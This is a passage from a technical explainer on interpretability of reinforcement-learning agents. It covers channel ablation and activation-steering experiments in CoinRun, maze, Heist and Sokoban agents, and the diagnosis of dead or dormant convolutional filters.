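Removing the buzzsaw pattern made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and hardly changed other failures. General damage to the agent's vision or movement would have increased those too. The second edit provides a further check, because it increased collisions with enemies but not with buzzsaws. It also increased collisions with enemies moving right, from 0.12 to 0.97 per cent. The edit may still have been precise, because enemies can turn round between when the agent should react and the collision.

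These results are much more informative than a single success rate because they show that the agent uses the pattern to avoid buzzsaws. This supports the label the researchers had given the pattern based on real frames.

The edited agent still avoided many buzzsaws. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points, while the edit raised it by 12.4, or 39 per cent as much. The researchers briefly tried repeating the edit, but could not raise this share above about 50 per cent without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

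The network has no connections that skip a layer, so all information from the image passes through the third convolutional layer. The remaining information about buzzsaws must therefore be in that layer's other channels, perhaps mixed with responses to other objects. Such mixing would explain why further edits caused wider damage. The 39 per cent figure is only a rough measure of blindness to buzzsaws, because an agent that detects one in half the frames may still jump in time.

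### Redirecting a maze agent

Removing a channel tests whether the agent needs it. A researcher can also insert an artificial signal into a channel to test whether this is enough to change what the agent does. Mini and colleagues used both approaches on the 11 cheese-tracking channels in their maze agent.

As a control for their test with activations from other mazes, they replaced the activations of 11 other channels chosen at random. To compare the two, they measured the average change in the agent's action probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes.

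| Replaced channels | Other maze has cheese in the same place | Other maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese in the other maze made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But these channels had a larger effect than random ones even when the cheese was in the same place, so they probably carry other information too. The changes are small partly because they are averaged over the whole maze, including many squares where the cheese barely affects the best move. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the results are weaker than they would expect if the channels represented only the cheese's position.

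They inserted a signal by changing one activation in channel 55, which outputs a 16 by 16 grid. They set the activation at a chosen position to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The layer has 32,768 activations, but changing this one often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This did not work for every location, and the agent was harder to redirect to squares far from its usual route to the top-right corner, where the cheese had always been during training.

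They measured the effect in mazes without cheese by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the shortest path to a chosen square. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels. Ten moves at these probabilities would have joint probabilities of 1.3 per cent and 2.6 per cent, respectively.

Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit. As with the buzzsaws, this suggests the researchers had not found everything the agent uses to detect cheese.

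Mini and colleagues also removed the effect of the cheese without choosing individual channels. They recorded the whole layer's activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference as the agent moved through the maze. This exactly reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese at the starting square. It is only an approximation elsewhere, but in many mazes the agent behaved as if the cheese were hidden. In 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Adding the difference did not similarly increase that probability, so the agent's attraction to cheese does not simply rise or fall as the difference is added or subtracted.

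### When zero has a meaning

Unlike the maze agent, which had one kind of object to find, the Heist agent has several. Its later channels distinguish them by level of activation, so disabling one channel would not selectively remove the response to one key.

The researchers tested how much activation levels matter in a cross-shaped maze with a key or the gem at the end of each arm. With unchanged activations, the agent went to the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials. When they added 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, it went to the green key first in 94 per cent. When they subtracted 5.8, it went to the red key first in 52 per cent. The agent could still find its way through the maze, although extreme values made it more likely to collect nothing.

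A likely explanation is that strongly negative activations in these channels mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and rise towards zero as the agent collects the objects there. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number to the activations therefore makes the start of the game look like a later stage, when the blue key is already gone.

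Zero is close to the normal activation for a part of the maze with nothing left to collect, so it is not a neutral value in this network. The researchers used this to steer the agent by setting the activations for three arms of the maze to zero. The agent always went to the fourth arm, although all the paths were still open. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of an arm, whatever object the arm contained. Leaving out one of the 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25 per cent.

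This is a clear case of spoofing. If a researcher zeroed these channels everywhere and the agent stopped collecting keys, the agent could have lost information it needed, or the zeros could have marked the whole maze as finished. Zeroing the channels in only some places distinguishes the two explanations, because the agent avoids exactly those places.

### Testing a planning mechanism in Sokoban

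Taufeeque and colleagues used ablation to test a more detailed account of how a network plays Sokoban. The network runs its three recurrent layers three times per move, and the account centres on its 59 path channels, which represent the future path of the agent or a box.

The ablation was designed to remove a channel's memory while keeping its activations fairly normal. At each step, it set the channel's stored value from the previous step to zero, and the network then recalculated the channel from its other inputs. The channel could still respond to the current board but could not carry a plan from one step to the next.

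| Channels that lost their memory | Fall in the share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between the middle and last rows is fair because both ablations remove the memory of the same number of channels. Path channels still mattered about four times as much as the others. The other channels also had some effect, which suggests that they too carry some useful information from one step to the next.

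Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels on 10,000 moves to make the agent take a different action from the one it would normally choose. Editing the channels that represent the next action worked at least 98.9 per cent of the time. Editing those for a box's future path worked 86.3 per cent of the time, and editing those for the agent's path worked only 53.2 per cent. The researchers attribute the last result to moves on which the agent is pushing a box, when the agent's path channels do not determine its action.

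The network builds a plan through the weights between its path channels. Some of the 3-by-3 filters extend activation from one square to the next in the direction of movement, while others extend it backwards from the target. For example, if the channel for pushing a box right is active at one square, a forward filter also activates it at the square to the right. Applying these filters repeatedly extends the path from both ends until the parts meet. Walls produce negative activations, which the same filters spread back along the path, weakening a blocked route.

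Other weights make competing directions suppress each other. The researchers tested this in a puzzle with two equally good routes for a box, down then right or right then down. In the normal network, the slightly stronger route suppressed the other within about two steps. When they zeroed the weights connecting the channels for pushing down and pushing right, both routes remained active. This ablation tests a specific prediction about what the weights do, so its result is easier to interpret than a drop in score.

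The researchers tested the role of walls in a similar way. In one puzzle, the unmodified network explored a route that ended at a wall, then switched to another route. When they made the negative activations at the wall positive, the network planned a path straight through the wall.

Less targeted ablations of the same network were harder to interpret. An LSTM uses gates, sets of values that control what it stores and outputs. Replacing the forget gate with its average lowered the share of puzzles solved by less than 3 per cent. Doing the same to any other gate left the network unable to solve any puzzles. This complete failure shows that the network needs those gates, but not what each one does.

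Most of this analysis concerns one trained network, but the researchers also examined four others trained from different random initial weights. They found path channels, filters that extend paths, and competition between directions in all four.

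## Dead filters and blank images

Activation maximisation sometimes returns a blank image, which may be plain black, plain white, or the noise the search started from. A filter with a blank image can still be active. A filter is dead only if its output after the ReLU is zero at every position of every frame the agent meets, and the search does not measure this. Researchers also call a unit dormant if it responds very weakly compared with the rest of its layer.

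In an earlier version of their paper, Dai and colleagues reported several dead first-layer filters in the Jaco agents, except in the one trained with randomised visuals and without proprioception. They linked this exception to that agent's need to rely on vision alone. An agent that needs less from its camera may well leave some filters unused, but this explanation assumes that filters with empty-looking images do nothing.

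### How a filter dies

With the effect of the ReLU written out, the earlier formula for the gradient of the training objective $J$ with respect to one weight becomes

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w(m,n)} = \sum_{x}\sum_{i,j} g(i,j)\;\mathbf{1}[z(i,j)>0]\;\, x(si+m,\ sj+n)$$

The outer sum runs over the frames $x$ in a training batch and the inner sum over the filter's positions. At each position, $z$ is the weighted sum including the bias, and $g$ is the derivative of $J$ with respect to the filter's output there. The factor $\mathbf{1}[z>0]$ is 1 where $z$ is positive and 0 elsewhere, because when $z$ is negative a small change to the weights leaves the output at zero. If $z$ is negative at every position of every frame, the gradients for the weights and the bias are both zero, and the filter stops learning.

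A single update can leave a filter dead. Training calculates the update from one batch, but the new weights apply to every frame. If the update pushes the weighted sum below zero everywhere, no later gradient can push it back, although the weights may drift for a while if the optimiser keeps a running average of past gradients. A dead filter in a deeper layer can also revive if the filters below it change and send it different inputs. A first-layer filter takes its inputs directly from the frames, so it can revive only when a new kind of frame appears, for example when the agent reaches a part of a game it has not seen before.

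A convolutional filter is less likely to die than a unit in a fully connected layer because it uses the same weights at every position, and one active position in one frame is enough to produce a gradient. Dai and colleagues trained on batches of 1,024 timesteps, so each first-layer filter, with 225 positions, had 230,400 chances per batch to be active. Each second-layer filter, with 36 positions, had 36,864 chances, and each fully connected unit had 1,024.

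The advantage is smaller than these figures suggest, because most patches of a simulated scene show the same plain surfaces. But a few edges can keep a filter alive. For example, a filter with weights of −1.1 and +1 and a bias of zero has a weighted sum of −0.05 over a plain surface of brightness 0.5, so it outputs zero across a whole table or floor. At a step from black to white, the sum is 1, and the filter can learn from that position.

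### Dormancy as a matter of degree

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined a score that compares a unit's average activation with the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{x}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ for input $x$, and $H$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold $\tau$. Suppose the average activations in a layer of four units are 3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The layer's average is 1, so each unit's score equals its average activation. With $\tau$ at 0, only the last unit is dormant, and it is also dead, at least on the sampled inputs. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the third unit is dormant too, although it still passes information on. Sokar and colleagues used a threshold of 0 to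 study the causes of dormancy and mostly used 0.1 to decide which units to reset.

A convolutional filter can be an important detector and still have a low score. Suppose 15 of the 16 first-layer filters in a robot network have an average activation of 1. The remaining filter outputs 10 at the target and 0 at the other 224 positions. Its average activation over positions and frames is 0.044, which gives a score of about 0.05. At a threshold of 0.1 the filter counts as dormant, even though it may be the only one that locates the target. Sokar and colleagues acknowledge that units with low activations can in theory affect what a network computes, but they expect these units to have less effect than highly active ones.

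The score also depends on how weights are scaled across layers. Dividing a filter's weights and bias by 100 and multiplying the next layer's weights for that filter by 100 leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, but reduces the filter's score to about a hundredth of what it was. A dormancy count is therefore most useful for following one network through training or comparing similar networks, and much less useful for deciding whether an agent needs a particular filter.

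### The almost black filter in the Jaco agent

In the Jaco agent trained with randomised visuals and proprioception, several first-layer filters appeared dead from their images. Dai and colleagues zeroed one whose image was almost black, and the agent's success rate fell from 81 to 72 per cent. A dead filter already outputs only zeros, so zeroing it cannot change the agent's behaviour, and the drop indicates that this filter was alive. The researchers used the case to argue for checking one interpretation method against another.

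This result covers only one filter in one agent, and the preprint does not state which test the figures come from. They are hard to match to the default scene, where the five agents trained this way averaged 99.1 per cent. The ablations used the best of the five, so that agent missed at most 2 of the 250 targets in the default scene. It would have scored at least 98 per cent on the 125 targets in the ablation test.

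The test with noisy images is a better candidate, because its average was 89.6 per cent, which means about 26 misses among all 250 targets. A baseline of 81 per cent means 24 misses among the 125 targets, so nearly all of the misses would have to lie in the half of the grid that the researchers used. This is possible if one height is much harder to reach than the other.

The paper may also have mixed up two agents. The best Jaco agent trained with randomised visuals but without proprioception reached about 80 per cent of the targets in the default scene, very close to the unexplained baseline of 81 per cent. If the 81 and 72 per cent belong to that agent, the black image and the drop come from different networks and the argument fails. However, the paper's discussion again names the agent with proprioception, and mentions more than one supposedly dead unit whose ablation worsened performance.

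The strength of the drop as evidence also depends on the test condition. In the default scene, repeating a test should give nearly the same result, so even a small drop would be evidence that the filter was active. With random noise in the images, a drop of 9 points could be chance, as could some of the improvements in the noisy tests. At a success rate of 81 per cent on 125 targets, the difference between two tests of the same unaltered agent has a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points.

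The case is therefore a good reason not to assume that a black image means a dead filter, but it is weak evidence of how often live filters produce black images. Recording the filter's activations would have shown whether it was alive.

### How an active filter can have a black image

Three imaginary filters illustrate how this could happen. They are not a diagnosis of the Jaco filter, whose weights and bias the paper does not report. Each covers 8 by 8 pixels in three colours and has 192 equal weights. If each weight is $w$, the bias is $b$ and the average of the patch's 192 colour values is $m$, the weighted sum is

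$$z = 192\,w\,m + b$$

With weights of −0.01 and a bias of 0.5, the sum is $0.5 - 1.92m$, where $m$ is the patch's average brightness. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 for a black patch and is positive whenever $m$ is below 0.26. The filter detects darkness, so its best image is black. It could respond to a shadow or a dark part of the robot.

If the bias is 0 instead, black is still the best patch, but the weighted sum is 0 for black and negative for every other patch. The filter is therefore dead, though it has the same weights and best image as the darkness detector.

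The last filter has weights of +0.01 and a bias of −3. A white patch gives its highest sum, −1.08, so this filter is dead too. Yet if the search maximises the weighted sum before the ReLU, it produces a bright white image that looks like that of a brightness detector.

| Weights | Bias | Response to frames | Image when maximising before the ReLU | Image when maximising after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
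| −0.01 | 0.5 | Active where average brightness is below 0.26 | Black | Unchanged noise |
| −0.01 | 0 | Dead | Black | Unchanged noise |
| +0.01 | −3 | Dead | White | Unchanged noise |

Maximising the output after the ReLU doesn't produce a distinctive image even for the darkness detector. The search starts from noise with an average brightness of 0.5, where the filter's weighted sum is about −0.46. The filter activates only when a patch averages below 0.26, which almost never happens with 192 random values. Its output is therefore zero at every position, and so is the gradient. Gradient ascent can start only if something else darkens part of the image, such as black borders that appear when the procedure shrinks or shifts it.

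The "unchanged noise" in the table still goes through scaling, shifting and blurring, which can leave it an almost even grey. This result also depends on the program handling a zero gradient sensibly. The pseudocode in Dai and colleagues' paper divides each gradient by its norm, so a silent filter makes it divide zero by zero. Without a safeguard, the pixels become undefined values, which some software may display as black.

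The paper's small stated step size is another reason to interpret this study's black images cautiously. Turning a 64-by-64 colour image of uniform noise completely black means moving it a distance of about 64, far more than 20 steps of that size can cover. Larger steps, contrast stretching, black borders or undefined pixels could each explain an almost black picture, and these explanations have different implications for the filter.

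An edge detector can also have a blank image if the search maximises the channel's average before the ReLU, because the filter's positive and negative weights cancel in that average. Researchers could avoid much of this ambiguity by publishing each filter's bias and the highest activation it reached during the search alongside its image.

### Shifting targets and harmless pruning

Sokar and colleagues found that dormant units accumulated during training in DQN and two other reinforcement learning algorithms. They looked for the cause in how such agents learn. DQN moves its estimates of the return towards targets calculated partly from its own estimates, so the targets change as the agent learns.

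To isolate this effect, the researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. With fixed labels, the share of dormant units fell over time. When they shuffled the labels at intervals, the share rose, with a jump at each shuffle.

The frames an agent sees also change during training, but this seems to matter less. Agents that learned from a fixed collection of recorded play still accumulated dormant units. When Sokar and colleagues also replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones, the number of dormant units fell.

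More gradient updates per step of play produced more dormant units, and a lower learning rate produced fewer. Making the layers up to four times as wide left the percentage of dormant units roughly the same. Replacing the ReLU with another activation function reduced dormancy only mildly, so the ReLU's zero gradient explains only part of it.

Sokar and colleagues found that dormant units usually stayed dormant in the last hidden layer, which is fully connected. They compared the units dormant at each point with those dormant earlier. When they permanently removed every unit they found dormant during training, the agents performed as well as before.

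With a threshold of 0, removing a unit cannot change the agent's behaviour on the sampled inputs, so the lack of immediate harm is expected. The removed units were also not needed later in training, which is more informative. Neither result shows that it is safe to remove units with small but non-zero activations, such as the hypothetical target detector with a score of 0.05.

Although removing dormant units did no harm, their accumulation may still reduce an agent's ability to learn. Sokar and colleagues took a network with many dormant units and trained it to copy a better agent. The network did worse as training continued, while one with fresh random weights kept improving. Their method, ReDo, gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. It improved DQN's scores, particularly with frequent updates. Resetting random units or the most active ones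 instead made performance collapse.

None of these experiments used PPO, the algorithm used to train the robot-arm and CoinRun agents. PPO's targets also change, because the return that the value output has to predict rises as the agent improves. The same mechanism could therefore operate in PPO, but its strength may differ.

### Dead units in dense and convolutional layers

Much of the evidence on inactive units concerns fully connected layers rather than convolutional filters. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured dormancy separately in the convolutional and fully connected layers of Rainbow agents trained on Atari games. They made every layer four times its usual width. The fully connected layer that receives the convolutional output had the highest share of dormant units, while the convolutional layers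 had little dormancy.

That dense layer normally receives a separate input for every position in every channel. Sokar and Castro replaced these inputs with one average per channel, a step called global average pooling. The number of dormant units fell and the scores rose. The change also removes many weights and all explicit information about position, so the result does not show why units had become dormant.

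Some convolutional layers are less active. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train agents on Procgen, a set of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun. They counted the dormant units in each layer of the Impala encoder, which has 15 convolutional layers. The first convolutional layer had few dormant units, but more accumulated in the early residual blocks, which are groups of layers whose output is added to their input. This accumulation was much smaller in a version of the encoder with global average pooling.

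Trumpp and colleagues think the dense layer may be responsible because it grows quickly with image size. In the narrowest network they tested, each dense unit has 4,096 inputs for a 64-pixel frame and 12,544 for a 112-pixel frame. With pooling, each unit has 64 inputs at either size. They did not test this explanation separately from the other effects of pooling.

These results make widespread death less likely among the first-layer filters that researchers usually visualise, though they do not rule it out in a particular agent. Both studies used larger networks than those of the robot agents, which had two convolutional layers. Neither study included robot arms or randomised colours, so the results cannot show how many of the Jaco filters were really dead.

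### Inputs far from zero

Norton tested a more specific cause in the Atari agents with frozen random filters. The first part of these networks that learns is the first dense layer, which has 64 units. In Pong, only a few of those units were still alive after training, even in agents that played well. One agent that scored 18.8 had three live units.

The proposed cause is that the layer's inputs lie far from zero compared with how much they vary. Norton calls the ratio the offset:

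$$\text{offset} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the list of average inputs, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of input $i$ across screens. Suppose a unit has a single input, which is 0.9 on half the screens and 1.1 on the other half. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the offset is 10. If the unit has a weight of −1 and a bias of zero, its weighted sums are −0.9 and −1.1, so it is dead. If we subtract the average from the inputs, they become −0.1 and 0.1, and the unit is active on half the screens.

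A Pong screen is mostly an unchanging background, and random filters pass its offset on to the next layer roughly unaltered. The median offset of their outputs was 27.5. When Norton kept the same game and random filters but subtracted the average screen from every screen, 59 to 63 of the 64 units stayed alive, compared with 3 to 6 without the subtraction.

This result overturned Norton's earlier conclusion that the number of live units measures how complex a game is. Agents with more live units also do not always perform better. In Breakout, dividing the dense layer's learning rate by 49 left 36 to 46 units alive, compared with 9 to 26 at the usual rate, but the agents scored lower. The slower rate may itself have held back learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more live units.

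Norton proposes a second factor, the amount one update can move a unit's weighted sum, but this is less firmly established. With the Adam optimiser, one step changes each weight by at most about the learning rate. If every input is 1 and all the changes push the sum in the same direction, the sum moves by up to about the learning rate times the number of inputs. Norton and Dai and colleagues both used a learning rate of 0.00025. At that rate, one step could move the sum by about 0.05 for a first-layer filter with 192 inputs in the robot network, and by about 0.78 for one of Norton's dense units, with 3,136 inputs.

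By this reasoning, first-layer filters are less exposed than dense units, even apart from the protection of sharing weights across positions. The offset can still affect them, because robot and Atari frames usually enter the network as values between 0 and 1 with no average subtracted, so a bright, unchanging scene gives the filters inputs far from zero. Norton's counts do not show how many trained filters die for this reason, because they cover dense units behind filters that are never trained.

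### Measuring gradients instead of activations

If the concern is that units stop learning, measuring how much they can still learn is more direct than measuring their output. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed such a measure in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*. Their score has the same form as Sokar and colleagues', but replaces a unit's average activation with the average size of its gradient, again divided by the average for the layer.

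They argue that activations become unreliable in newer network designs for several reasons. In a residual network, a unit's output is combined with another branch's, so the activation measured afterwards reflects both. Normalisation layers rescale activations, which can make a weak unit look strong or a useful one look weak. With a leaky ReLU, a unit whose weighted sum is negative can still learn, so an output near zero no longer indicates a dead unit.

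Liu and colleagues tested this on a simulated dog that learns to walk, using a residual network with normalisation. ReDo, which selects units by their activations, reset many that still had large gradients and missed many with small ones. Selecting units by gradient led to better learning on this task. In plain networks, the two methods performed about equally well. Impala's residual layers have the kind of structure that Liu and colleagues warn about, so activation-based counts may be less reliable there than in its first layer. The robot network has no residual branches, so activations are a reasonable measure of its filters.

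Detecting a dead ReLU unit from gradients requires the gradient of the objective with respect to the weighted sum before the ReLU or the unit's weights. The gradient with respect to the unit's output can be large even if the unit is dead, because a higher output might change the objective.

A gradient score is also the wrong measure for a finished agent. Gradients can become small because training has gone well, and a filter that no longer changes may be indispensable. Rescaling affects this score too, but in the opposite direction. Dividing a filter's weights by 100 and multiplying the next layer's by 100 makes the gradient at the filter's output 100 times as large. Ablation avoids this problem because removing the filter has the same effect before and after the rescaling.

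### Testing a filter that looks dead

The simplest way to check whether a filter is dead is to run recorded frames through the network and note the filter's highest weighted sum before the ReLU, across all frames and positions. If that value is positive, the filter is not dead. Otherwise, the filter outputs zero on all of those frames, but they may be too few or too similar to include an input that activates it.

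For a first-layer filter, it can be possible to prove from the weights and bias that the filter is dead, without any recordings. With colour values between 0 and 1, the largest possible weighted sum is the bias plus all the positive weights. If this is zero or less, no frame can activate the filter. The imaginary filter with weights of +0.01 and a bias of −3 reaches at most −1.08, so it is certainly dead.

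Added noise can break this rule if it pushes colour values outside the normal range. The filter with weights of −0.01 and no bias is dead on every ordinary frame. But if noise makes some values in a black patch negative, the weighted sum there is positive about half the time. So a filter that is dead in the default scene can be active in a test with noisy images.

Checking whether a deeper filter is dead requires recorded frames. If the filter is inactive on all $n$ independently chosen frames, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the fraction of such frames that activate it is about $3/n$, or one in a thousand for 3,000 frames. Consecutive frames are nearly identical and provide much less evidence, so it is better to sample frames from many episodes. For an agent trained with domain randomisation, the recordings should include randomised scenes as well as the default one.

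Ablation then tests whether the agent uses the filter. For a dead filter, the network's outputs should be identical before and after zeroing, which also checks that the code disables the right channel. For other filters, it helps to compare zeroing with replacing the channel by its average:

| Activations on recorded frames | Effect of zeroing | Effect of using the average | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
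| Zero everywhere | None | None | Dead on these frames |
| Strong, but only at a few positions | Performance falls | Performance falls | Detects something small or rare |
| Nearly constant | Performance falls | Little change | Later layers rely on it as a constant |
| Varied | Little change | Little change | Another filter does the same job, or the agent barely uses this one |

Norton used a similar test on whole groups of units. Silencing all the units counted as alive should ruin the score, and silencing all those counted as dead should leave it about the same. The test passed in the first Breakout experiments, only just passed in Space Invaders, and failed in three other experiments. Norton did not run it on the Pong agents whose live units rose from 3–6 to 59–63, so it is unclear how many of the extra units those agents used.

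The counting rule may partly explain the failures. Norton's main rule counts a unit as alive only if its weighted sum is positive on at least 1 per cent of the screens, so a unit that responds to a rare but decisive event can count as dead. A researcher studying a single filter can avoid such a cut-off by finding the frames that activate the filter most and ablating it in episodes where those frames occur.
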